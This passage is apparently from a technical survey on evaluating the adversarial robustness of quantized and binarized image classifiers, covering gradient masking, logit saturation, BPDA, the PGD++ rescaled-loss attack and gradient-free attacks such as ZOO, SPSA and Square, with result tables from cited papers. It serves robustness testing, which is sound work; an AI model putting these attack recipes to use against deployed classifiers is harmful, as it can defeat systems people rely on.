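| ReLU6, 2 bits | 78.97 | 48.90 | 59.44 |

The white-box figure for tanh is close to the 70.51% that Rakin and colleagues had reported for their own fixed 2-bit network. That network had passed the second check, with 71.8% under FGSM, so the transfer check caught what the comparison of PGD with FGSM had missed. At least 9.46% of the images have adversarial examples that white-box PGD failed to find. (Lin and colleagues write that the transferred attack succeeded less often than the white-box one. Their numbers show the opposite, which is what their argument needs.)

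With ReLU6, the order of the two attacks returns to normal and the gain disappears, so two-bit rounding alone didn't produce the 71.03%. Under transferred attacks, both rounded networks do worse than the full-precision one. This is partly because their clean accuracy is lower, but they also lose slightly more accuracy between clean and transferred inputs, about 20 points each compared with 18 for the full-precision network.

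Lin and colleagues blame the tanh function. Its slope is 1 at zero but only about 0.01 at an input of 3, and the straight-through estimator doesn't help because it replaces only the rounding, not the tanh. Adversarial training may also push activations into the flat regions, since this weakens the attack that generates the training examples. This is plausible, but Lin and colleagues did not measure the slopes, and ReLU6 is completely flat below 0 and above 6.

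### Binarized networks with oversized logits

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa tested binarized networks on MNIST in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*. The first layer stayed in full precision, and the hidden layers had weights and activations of −1 or +1. For the black-box test, they transferred FGSM examples from a small, smooth substitute model.

At a perturbation limit of 0.3, the largest binarized network kept 78% accuracy under white-box FGSM, compared with 17% for a full-precision network of the same shape. Under transferred FGSM, the binarized network kept only 39%, compared with 73% for the full-precision one. White-box FGSM therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 39% of the test images. The gap between white-box and transfer accuracy was smaller in smaller binarized networks. As the number of filters in the first layer increased from 64 to 128 to 256, white-box accuracy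 rose from 59% to 70% to 78%, while transfer accuracy rose from 46% to 55% and then fell to 39%. Larger binarized networks would seem safer if they were tested only with the white-box attack.

The binarized network also fails the check that sets no limit on the size of the change. Under one such attack, a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, the largest binarized network kept 22% accuracy after 100 steps and 19% after 1,000. The full-precision networks had reached zero well before 1,000 steps. An adversarially trained binarized network seemed to do better, with 29% accuracy after 100 steps, but it also fell to 19% after 1,000.

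Galloway and colleagues suspected two kinds of masking. The first is the saturation described earlier, in which logits about four times larger than normal left almost no error signal. They compare it to defensive distillation, an earlier defence that also inflated the logits and that other researchers had broken.

In a control experiment, they added a small learned scaling factor to the hidden layers, which kept the logits small but left the weights and activations binary. White-box accuracy fell from 78% to 16%, about the same as in full precision. Transfer accuracy was 54%, so the white-box attack was again stronger than the transfer attack, as expected. Saturation can therefore account for essentially all of the binarized network's advantage under white-box FGSM.

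Full-precision networks can saturate in the same way. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data so confident that their gradients came out as zero, and traces the problem to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. On another of its networks, raising the perturbation limit did not always strengthen the attack, which fails the fourth check. A modified loss based on logits solved the problem.

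The second explanation is that a binarized network's gradients are discontinuous, which Galloway and colleagues consider harder to overcome. They trained tiny networks to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With one hidden layer binarized, the derivative with respect to an input had sharp edges and peaks, and its shape kept changing during training. When they doubled the number of hidden units, the derivative was flat almost everywhere. Discontinuity alone did not stop FGSM, since the scaled network's gradients were also discontinuous and it kept only 16%. Discontinuity could still hinder longer attacks that need a reliable direction at every step, but a toy network with two inputs is weak evidence for that.

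### Putting a number on masking

The checks give only a pass or a fail, and some of them are slow. Gomes looked for faster measures that would also show how badly a network masks its gradients. The two that worked best use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The first compares the change that FGSM makes with the one that ten-step PGD makes. The second averages the similarity between PGD's changes after consecutive steps. If the gradient at the original image is a good guide, PGD should keep moving in nearly the same direction, and both scores should be high.

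Nine of the eleven published defences scored between 0.65 and 0.77 on the first measure at 8/255. The other two, Adversarial Interpolation (0.45) and Feature Scatter (0.48), were the ones whose accuracy AutoAttack reduced most relative to PGD. A network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 scored 0.07.

But an ordinary, undefended ResNet-18 scored 0.06, and PGD easily reduced its accuracy to zero. A low score therefore means that the gradient changes direction quickly, which does not always stop an attack. A high score does not rule out masking either, because the measure treats PGD's direction as the best one. If PGD and FGSM follow the same misleading gradient, they will agree. Gomes also warns that scores depend on the architecture, so a tester needs a robust network of the same design for comparison. None of the networks was quantized.

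Another approach checks the computed gradient against the actual change in the loss. *DRIFT* (2025) moves an image a small distance η forwards and backwards along a random direction v, and compares the measured slope with the one that the gradient predicts:

[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η  ≈  v · ∇ₓL

With η between 0.0001 and 0.01, the mismatch was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, which *DRIFT* treats as evidence against masking. If those are absolute differences, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the error could be as large as the slope being measured. The median gradient had a length of 1.67, and a standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the slope along a random direction would typically be only about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004.

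Rounding makes this test harder to interpret. On the 2-bit grid, the straight-through estimator gives a slope of 1 at an input of 0.35. With η = 0.01, the measured slope is 0 because both points round to 0.333. With η = 0.2, the points round to 0 and 0.667, and the slope is 1.67. A mismatch at tiny η should therefore be expected even when the straight-through gradient works well. Values of η comparable to the attack's steps make more sense.

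A plot of the loss around an image can be as informative as a score. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows a spiky loss surface for a defence that used random preprocessing. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother but left a significant local minimum, so the randomness explained only part of the problem.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) tests the attack instead of the gradient. Its "binarization test" turns the defended network into a two-class classifier that is certain to have an adversarial example for every test input, then measures how often the attack finds one. The name does not refer to binarized weights. To pass, an attack must succeed on at least 95% of inputs. The original attack on one published defence succeeded on 4%. The test avoids the main weakness of the five checks because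 the right answer is known in advance, but some evaluations passed with attacks that were too weak.

### Masking that comes from training

A network can mask its gradients without rounding anything. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues trained a full-precision network on FGSM examples, and its accuracy was 94.18% under white-box FGSM and 51.65% under transferred FGSM. (The transfer figure may be a copying error, because the paper also reports 51.65% as a second network's white-box result, and it fits that network's other results.) Gomes trained a network on FGSM examples at 16/255. It classified 71.0% of clean images correctly, but 77.0% after FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% after FGSM at 16/255. The network had learned to resist FGSM specifically, and PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

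PGD can fail in the same way. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. Every part of it was differentiable, and it had a skip connection, a shortcut that usually helps gradients to flow. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained the front end for at most one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

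| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91 |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 88 |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75 |
| PGD with gradients estimated from outputs | 5 |
| Square, AutoAttack's black-box attack | 1 |
| PGD that skips the front end on the backward pass | 0 |

Without the front end, ordinary PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. The front end barely changes the image, so an attack can skip it on the backward pass and still approximate the gradient well. That attack succeeded every time. The model fails the third check by a wide margin. The front-end models that Boytsov and colleagues tested at increasing perturbation limits also failed the fourth, because gradient attacks left their accuracy above zero even at a limit of 1, where every pixel can take any value.

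A search for numerical errors found none that would explain the result. The exact gradient was apparently correct but useless, while a rough estimate from the outputs worked well. One possible reason is that the loss has fine ripples, which dominate the exact slope but largely cancel out over longer distances. In that case, a finite-difference test with a very small η would not have detected the problem.

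A correct straight-through estimator is not enough to rule out masking in a quantized defence, especially one that includes adversarial training. Black-box attacks don't always reveal masking either. When Boytsov and colleagues picked one of three such models at random for each query, accuracy under the Square attack rose from 1% to 74%, but accuracy under the attack that skipped the front end was still only 3%.

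## Restoring useful gradients in binarized networks

Skipping a component on the backward pass, which broke Boytsov and colleagues' front end, also works on rounding steps. It does not help when a network's outputs are so confident that the loss is flat, which needs a different fix. A low-precision network can have both problems, so adding a straight-through estimator may fix only one of them.

### A stand-in for the rounding step

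Athalye and colleagues start with defences that process the input and then pass it to an ordinary classifier. Call the processing step g and the classifier f, so that the defended model computes f(g(x)). If g(x) stays close to x, the straight-through estimator gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker rounds the input, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded input, and applies the resulting step to the unrounded one. Athalye and colleagues used this method to bypass bit-depth reduction, one of five input transformations that another group had proposed for ImageNet classifiers. Their attacks reduced accuracy to 0% even for the strongest of the five, at the smallest perturbation limit that group had considered.

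The general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), handles a rounding step anywhere in the network, and its stand-in need not be the identity:

1. Run the real network forwards, with all its rounding.
2. On the way back, use the derivative of a smooth, similarly shaped function in place of each rounding step's derivative.
3. Take a PGD step and clip the input back to within the limit.
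4. Check the result on the real network.

The smooth stand-in belongs only on the backward pass. An attacker who also uses it on the forward pass gets the exact gradient of a different model, computed from activations that the defended model never produces. Athalye and colleagues tried using it on both passes against two defences. The attack failed completely against one and was many times less effective than BPDA against the other.

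The second of those defences was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of bits. With l levels, bit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/l, so ten levels turn 0.66 into 1111110000. Its designers wrote their own attack for these discrete inputs, and a CIFAR-10 network kept 50% accuracy under it at a limit of 0.031. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit with a ramp:

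min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

The ramp's slope is 1 for every bit that is on and 0 for every bit that is off. The paper derives the bits by rounding the ramp down, which would give 0 almost everywhere, whereas rounding up gives the right code. This doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the slope. Accuracy fell to 1% at a limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. In their own tests, transferred examples had lowered that figure to 67%, which was a warning sign. BPDA lowered it to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. The network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training.

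### When the stand-in misleads

On a coarse grid, a substitute gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose that on the 2-bit grid the loss depends on the rounded value r as −(r − 0.45)², so the attacker wants r as close to 0.45 as possible. An input of 0.45 rounds to 0.333, where the slope of the loss is about +0.23, so an attacker using the straight-through estimator would increase the input. But an input of 0.55 rounds to 0.667, which is past the peak and farther from it, and the loss falls from −0.014 to −0.047.

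Extra steps can average out some of these errors, but if the predicted and actual changes in the loss often have opposite signs, the tester should try another stand-in.

Binarized activations are the hardest case, because the sign function has only two output values and one large jump between them. Designers replace it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, and their choices vary. *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared seven kinds of binarized network that use different approximations. An attacker who uses the software's default gradient also uses the designer's approximation. A common one passes the gradient only where the activation lies between −1 and 1, so an activation of 1.2 contributes nothing, even if the attack could eventually flip it. The attacker can instead choose an approximation that passes the gradient over a wider range.

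Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can also replace parts of a network that are already differentiable, if that makes the gradient more useful. This suggests a further test of Rakin and colleagues' tanh-based defence, in which an attacker replaces the flat tanh as well as the rounding.

BPDA can fall short even with a sensible stand-in. Defense-GAN cleans an image by searching for the closest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect search would have returned unchanged. The actual search is imperfect and altered them, and an attack with BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time. The defence seemed to benefit from the search's errors, which are a poor reason to trust it.

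Some classifiers have no obvious substitute for the missing gradient. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, studied models that turn the input into thermometer bits, group the bits into addresses, and look up in a table whether each pattern occurred in training. Changing one bit selects a different table entry, which may be unrelated to the first. They conclude that direct gradient attacks do not apply, and use search and transfer instead.

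### Weight-binarized networks that resisted PGD

Gupta and Ajanthan began with a result that looked like good news for binarized networks. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers using PGD with a limit of 8/255, 20 steps and a step size of 2/255. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Network | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
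| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 |

None of these networks had adversarial training. The networks that binarize only their weights have ordinary gradients, so PGD should work about as well on them as on the full-precision versions.

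Gupta and Ajanthan then ran three of the usual checks for gradient masking on ResNet-18. Raising the perturbation limit showed no sign of masking, which they attribute to PGD's random first step. Adding more steps did not improve the attack, which they count as a sign of masking. That result alone is ambiguous, because an attack on a truly robust network also levels off. The transfer check settles the matter, because examples built on the full-precision network did more damage to the binarized networks than running PGD on them directly.

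They ruled out randomness, since the networks have none, and shattered gradients, since the networks can learn from scratch by gradient descent. The second argument is weaker for networks with binary activations, because they learn from approximate gradients. That left vanishing or exploding gradients as the possible cause.

### The error signal and the Jacobian

Write a for the logits, p for the probabilities that softmax computes from them, and y for the correct label as a vector with a single 1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

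∇ₓL = (p − y) · J

The first factor is the error signal. The second is the Jacobian J, in which each row is the gradient of one class's logit with respect to the input. Either factor can make an attack fail.

Now multiply all the logits by a positive number β before the softmax. The largest logit stays the largest, so every prediction remains the same, and an adversarial example for the rescaled network is also one for the original. But the gradient becomes

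∇ₓL(β) = β · (p(β) − y) · J

Here β appears twice. It scales the Jacobian in proportion, and it changes the probabilities exponentially. With two classes whose logits differ by 40, the results are:

| β | Probability of the wrong class | That probability × β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.17 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |
| 0.06 | 0.083 | 0.005 |
| 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.0005 |

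The last column is proportional to the size of the gradient. The gradient vanishes if β is too large and shrinks if β is too small, with a broad maximum in between.

FGSM and PGD ignore the gradient's size, so the first row would do no harm if computers had unlimited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 and its error signal becomes exactly 0. (The same happens in 64-bit arithmetic at this gap.) The wrong class's error signal, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, doesn't round to 0 because floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero. The computed gradient therefore includes the term that raises the wrong logit but not the equally weighted term that lowers the correct one, so its signs can be wrong. Beyond a gap of about 104, both terms are zero and the attack has no gradient to use.

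Gupta and Ajanthan measured how often the gradient vanished by using the length of its sign vector, which is the square root of the number of nonzero entries. For a CIFAR-10 image, this length is about 55.4 when no entry is zero. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, the average over 500 correctly classified images was 43.9. If each image's gradient either vanished completely or not at all, about 21% of the images had no gradient. That would account for most of the 29% of correctly classified images that withstood PGD. Rescaling the logits restored the full length.

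The average length was also already full for the ResNet-18 with binary activations, so missing entries cannot explain its 8.57%. The more likely cause is a wrong direction, resulting from the lost term, the approximate backward pass or both.

With more than two classes, β also affects the gradient's direction, even in exact arithmetic. A large β puts almost all the weight on the strongest wrong class, while a small β weights the wrong classes almost equally. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* gives an early hint of such effects. For one handwritten digit, the direction of change that fooled a binarized network reversed at a softmax temperature between 0.6 and 0.7, but it did not reverse for a full-precision network.

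In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a published full-precision CIFAR-10 defence on which PGD did badly. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero. They divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, and this rescaling alone made PGD far more effective.

### Two ways to choose the scale

Gupta and Ajanthan want a β that keeps the error signal above some minimum and the singular values of βJ close to 1. The second condition keeps the error signal from growing or shrinking much as it travels back to the input.

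Their first method, Network Jacobian Scaling, sets β to the inverse of the mean singular value of J, estimated from 100 test images. For ResNet-18, the mean was 8.09 in full precision and 35.3 with binary weights, so β is about 0.028 for the binary network. Multiplying J by a constant does not by itself change an attack that uses only gradient signs, so the rule can help only by making the probabilities less extreme. It probably works because networks with a large Jacobian tend to have large logits too.

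A second step therefore makes sure that the correct class's probability stays at least ρ below 1. Let d be the number of classes and γ the gap between the largest and smallest logits. Each of the d − 1 wrong classes trails the winner by at most γ, so the winner's probability is at most

1 / (1 + (d − 1)·exp(−βγ))

Requiring this to be less than 1 − ρ and solving for β gives

β < −log( ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ)) ) / γ

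With 10 classes, ρ = 0.01 and a gap of 40, the fraction is 0.01/(9 × 0.99), or 0.00112. Its negative logarithm is 6.79, and dividing by 40 gives about 0.17. Any β below that is small enough. This is the upper limit if all nine wrong classes trail by the full 40, but a somewhat larger β would also work if some are closer.

The second step can account for most of the scaling. In the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, the mean singular value was 1.11, so the Jacobian rule alone would have left the logits almost unchanged. After scaling, the mean was 0.224, which suggests the bound reduced β about fivefold.

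Their second method, Hessian Norm Scaling, needs no ρ. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the input changes, and the method picks the β that makes it largest for each image. If β is too large or too small, the Hessian vanishes, so the maximum avoids both extremes. In networks built from ReLU units, J is constant almost everywhere, and the Hessian reduces to

β² · Jᵀ (diag(p) − p·pᵀ) J

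With two classes, its size is proportional to β²·p·(1 − p), where p is the probability of either class. It is largest when βγ ≈ 2.4. For a gap of γ = 40, that means β ≈ 0.06, which gives the correct class a probability of about 92%.

Gupta and Ajanthan search 100 equally spaced values of β and compute J only once per image. They calculate the ends of the range from the bound above, using two extreme values of ρ and setting γ to the gap to the runner-up. For 10 classes and a gap of 40, the range runs from about 0.003 to 4.2, so only four values lie below 0.17. A logarithmic grid would cover the useful region better.

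The complete attack, which they call PGD++, differs from PGD only in its loss:

1. Start from a random point close to the original image.
2. Choose β by either method. With the Hessian method, do this once per image and keep the value.
3. Run the real network, multiply the logits by β, and compute the cross-entropy loss.
4. Step in the direction of the gradient's sign and clip the result to within the limit.
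5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and test the final image on the original network.

For one-step attacks on a ResNet-18, plain FGSM took 0.015 seconds to generate an example, the Jacobian method took 0.016 and the Hessian method took 0.093.

### Results without adversarial training

The limit was again 8/255, with 20 steps and one random start. These are the accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10:

| Network | PGD | PGD++ (Jacobian) | PGD++ (Hessian) |
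|---|---|---|---|
| *Binary weights* | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 26.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | 47.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 26.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| *Binary weights and activations* | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 8.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| VGG-16 | 78.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

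The networks were the same in every column, so almost every image on which PGD had failed did have an adversarial example within the limit. The VGG-16 with binary activations had an apparent robustness of 78.01% only because of the loss the attack used. Rescaling also made the single-step attack, FGSM, much more effective. On the VGG-16 with binary weights, the Hessian method lowered accuracy under FGSM from 57.55% to 3.43%.

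The results were somewhat less clear-cut in two other kinds of test. With a limit on the Euclidean size of the change, the ResNet-50 with binary activations kept 6.68% accuracy under the better version of PGD++, compared with 19.41% under PGD. On CIFAR-100, the better version reduced the accuracy of the weight-binarized networks to between 0.00% and 2.33% at a limit of 4/255.

A larger step size did not achieve the same result. Gupta and Ajanthan tried a range of step sizes for plain PGD, and none reduced the accuracy of the binarized ResNet-18s to zero. A larger step does not help if the gradient is zero or its signs are wrong.

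Changing the loss did help, even without β. Croce and Hein's DLR loss divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. PGD with this loss also reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0.00%. DeepFool, an older attack based on differences between logits, reduced the accuracy of the VGG-16 with binary activations to 12.12%. The success of attacks that avoid saturation strongly supports saturation as the main cause. Saturation may also explain why only the DLR-based attack broke the QCLR defence.

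But DLR was not always enough. On the ResNet-18 with binary activations, it left 4.57%, compared with 0.03% for PGD++. It uses only the few largest logits, whereas rescaled cross-entropy uses all of them, and with approximate gradients the extra information may help. (On a small MNIST network, PGD++ also changed more predictions than a combinatorial attack designed for binarized networks.)

Saturation can also inflate robustness scores computed without an attack. One such score, CLEVER, estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, the estimate was 0.859 on the original logits, 0.345 with the Hessian method, and 0.885 with an arbitrary β of 0.01. Scaling the logits by β changes no prediction, so the true distance can't depend on β. Testers should therefore check how large a binarized network's logits were before relying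 on its CLEVER score.

### Binary weights after adversarial training

Gupta and Ajanthan then trained a full-precision ResNet-18 and three versions with weights binarized by different methods, all on adversarial examples from seven-step PGD. The table shows the networks' accuracies in percent at 8/255. BBA is the Brendel and Bethge attack, a much slower method that starts from an input the network already misclassifies.

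| Network | PGD | PGD, β = 0.1 | BBA | PGD++ (Jacobian) | PGD++ (Hessian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 48.73 | 61.27 | 48.43 | 47.17 | 48.54 |
| BinaryConnect | 41.29 | 54.24 | 40.14 | 39.35 | 39.34 |
| GD-tanh | 42.77 | 56.78 | 42.94 | 42.14 | 42.30 |
| MD-tanh-S | 41.34 | 54.22 | 40.69 | 40.76 | 40.67 |

The binarized networks keep about 39–42% accuracy under PGD++, and the full-precision network keeps about 47%. Adversarial training therefore gives binarized networks real resistance to these attacks, but binary weights lower accuracy under attack by 5 to 8 points.

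On adversarially trained networks, PGD++ improves on PGD by at most 2 points, because there is little saturation to correct. Before rescaling, the average error signal was 0.233 in one such network, compared with 0.006 in the ResNet-18 with binary weights and ordinary training.

The attack is 12 to 14 points worse in the column for β = 0.1, so choosing a small scale without testing it is risky. The logits of these networks are already moderate, and dividing them by ten makes the probabilities nearly equal. The attack then tries to raise all nine wrong classes together, though it needs only one to win. Tests with different values of ρ also suggest that scaling the logits down too much weakens the attack. Accuracy for the full-precision network was 47.66% when the correct class's probability had to stay a billionth below 1, and 57.57% when it had to stay below one half. A tester should try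 several scales, including no scaling, and count an image as robust only if it survives the attack at every scale.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) independently found similar results in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, using Croce and Hein's AutoAttack. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 41.50% accuracy in full precision and 39.13% with binary weights. For ResNet-34, the figures were 43.26% and 40.34%. The gap was much wider for ResNet-50, at 43.24% and 31.18%.

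Liu and colleagues also trace the large logits to the scale of the binary weights. A common initialization makes weights smaller in layers with more inputs, but weights of −1 and +1 lack that correction. In a final layer with 512 inputs and no pruning, this makes the logits 16 times larger than they would be with that initialization. Gradients then vanish for correctly classified inputs and explode for misclassified ones. Liu and colleagues add a normalization layer just before the softmax to cancel the extra factor.

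This also matters for the defender, because adversarial training needs useful gradients to generate its examples. Adding the layer to the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with binary weights raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.18% to 37.25%, so some of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from binary weights came from badly scaled logits. Liu and colleagues got 45.06% from a ResNet-34 with random binary weights by searching for a robust subset of the weights to keep, without training them. That is slightly better than the adversarially trained full-precision ResNet-34, so a network with binary weights can still be competitively robust.

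### Later tests and remaining limits

PGD++ with the Hessian method fixes β before the attack starts, but the gap between the logits shrinks as the attack makes progress. A β suited to a gap of 40 is far too small for a gap of 2. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, therefore recompute the scale at every step. They set

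β = t / (largest logit − second-largest logit)

and choose the t that maximises the product in the last column of the earlier β table, so that rounding errors are as small as possible in comparison. An earlier version of the loss simply used t = 1. With two classes, the best value satisfies t = 1 + e⁻ᵗ, which gives about 1.28.

The largest effect was on neural level sets, the full-precision defence that Croce and Hein had rescaled. After 100 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 79.12% with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.12% with the new loss. But fixing t at 1 gave 40.15%, and a loss that subtracts one logit from another gave 40.07%. On the other CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255, recomputing the best t improved on t = 1 by less than 0.2 points. In these networks, none of which was quantized, avoiding saturation clearly mattered, but the exact choice of t made little difference.

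Binarization doesn't always cause saturation. Gupta and Ajanthan report that ordinary FGSM and PGD completely defeated binarized ImageNet networks, and that PGD++ did no better. These networks keep their first and last layers in full precision and use scaling factors in between, which probably keeps the logits moderate. Gupta and Ajanthan give no figures for this experiment, but Zhao and colleagues later found that white-box attacks at a limit of 0.03 reduced all seven of their binarized ImageNet networks to 0% accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at the same limit, plain PGD left the seven binarized networks with between 0% and 4.64% of their clean accuracy, compared with 7.87% for the full-precision network.

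At a much smaller limit, 0.003, the order on ImageNet reversed. The binarized networks kept 5.72–26.33% of their clean accuracy under PGD, while the full-precision network kept 2.46%. (Zhao and colleagues give the limit as 0.003 in their text but 0.03 in the table caption.) They did not repeat the test with rescaled logits, so it is unclear how much of the binarized networks' advantage is real.

Rescaling multiplies the whole Jacobian by one number, so it cannot restore a direction in which the Jacobian is zero or correct a poor approximation of a rounding step. Gupta and Ajanthan tested only binary networks, although they expect PGD++ to work on networks with more bits if those networks have the same fault. Their adversarially trained networks had binary weights but full-precision activations, so the tests left out fully binary networks with adversarial training, the combination most likely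 to mask gradients.

Zhao and colleagues did test that combination. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with binary weights and activations kept 68.01% of its clean accuracy under PGD at 0.03, but only 22.22% under the black-box Square attack. (Their table also lists these figures for another attack on the full-precision network, probably by mistake, but their text agrees with this reading.) PGD therefore failed to find adversarial examples for roughly 46% of the images that the network had classified correctly. They didn't try rescaling the logits or using another stand-in for the sign function, so either the logit scale or the stand-in could be responsible.

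## Attacking without the defended model's gradients

The Square attack fooled Zhao and colleagues' adversarially trained binary network on many images where PGD had failed. Square doesn't use the network's gradients, so it needs neither a differentiable substitute for the rounding steps nor a rescaled loss. But rounding can disable some gradient-free attacks as thoroughly as it disables FGSM.

### Queries, random search and substitutes

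An attacker who can see a network's output scores can estimate its gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. ZOO (zeroth-order optimization) moves one input value at a time, up and then down by a small constant h, and divides the difference between the two results by 2h, so a full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) moves all the input values at once, each up or down at random, and averages the gradient estimates from many random draws.

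Rounding distorts ZOO's gradient estimates more than SPSA's. On the flat steps of the 2-bit grid, a small h gives a slope of 0, as in the finite-difference check for masking. For an input of 0.495 and h = 0.01, the two test points fall on either side of a boundary, so the estimate is 16.7, although the grid's average slope is 1. SPSA can also encounter flat steps and jumps, but it smooths them out by perturbing many activations in each draw and averaging over the draws.

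Square uses random search. It changes a randomly chosen square of the image and keeps the change if the scores move closer to a misclassification, so the scores must be precise enough to show small improvements. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA need only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack starts from an input that the network already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original. GeoDA estimates the direction of the nearest class boundary.

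The remaining option is to attack a substitute model and use the resulting examples against the target. This fails if the substitute is too different from the target, or if the attack stops too soon. *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) measured transfer between full-precision ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. About 90% of PGD examples transferred, but only 3.9% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which stops just past the decision boundary. When the wrong class's logit had to lead by 30, 82.9% transferred, although the average Euclidean size of the change rose from 0.18 to 0.99.

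| Attack | Output needed | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | Two queries per input value | Flat steps and jumps |
| SPSA | Scores | Many random draws per step | Too few draws or steps |
| Square | Scores | One query per step | Scores too coarse, or random |
| Boundary, GeoDA | Labels | Thousands of queries per image | Large changes, poor starting points |
| Substitute | Labels, or none | Training data and one round of queries | Substitute too different |

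A tester who owns the model can run SPSA, Square and a transfer attack, since they fail for different reasons. The original full-precision network is a convenient first substitute for the transfer attack. An outsider who sees only labels has to choose between the attacks in the last two rows, and using a substitute becomes more efficient as the number of images grows.

### ZOO and SPSA on rounded activations

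Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, compared five attacks on networks with 1 to 4 bits. They trained each network separately, without adversarial training, and kept the input layer and the last layer in full precision. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, for networks with both weights and activations rounded:

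| Attack | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| FGSM | 12 | 66 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| BIM | 7 | 66 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3 | 11 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| SPSA | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ZOO | 0 | 56 | 83 | 76 | 73 |

BIM is repeated FGSM without a random start. FGSM, BIM and SPSA could change each pixel value by at most 0.03. ZOO and Carlini–Wagner had no fixed limit and searched for the smallest change that worked, so any accuracy above zero in their rows means the attack failed to find an adversarial example that must exist.

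ZOO failed on most images for every network with rounded activations, but it succeeded every time on networks with only their weights rounded, at all four bit widths. The rounded activations therefore cause the failure, which Bernhard and colleagues attribute to the flat steps and jumps described above. Increasing the iterations from 100 to 1,000 barely changed accuracy. The steps and jumps probably also explain Rakin and colleagues' earlier result, in which ZOO never succeeded against rounded networks. A larger h, comparable to the grid spacing, would be worth trying before giving up on ZOO.

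When ZOO succeeded, it needed only very small changes, with an average Euclidean size of 0.13 on the 2-bit network, compared with 0.60 for Carlini–Wagner. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that ZOO estimates the true gradient better than the straight-through estimator wherever the surface is smooth. A simpler explanation is that ZOO fooled the 2-bit network on only a few percent of the images, probably those already closest to a decision boundary.

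SPSA did far better than BIM on the fully binarized network, lowering accuracy to 16%, compared with 66% for BIM at the same limit. BIM therefore missed adversarial examples for about half of the images. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, SPSA lowered the binarized network's accuracy to 40% and BIM to 79%. With two or more bits, the two attacks did about equally well on SVHN.

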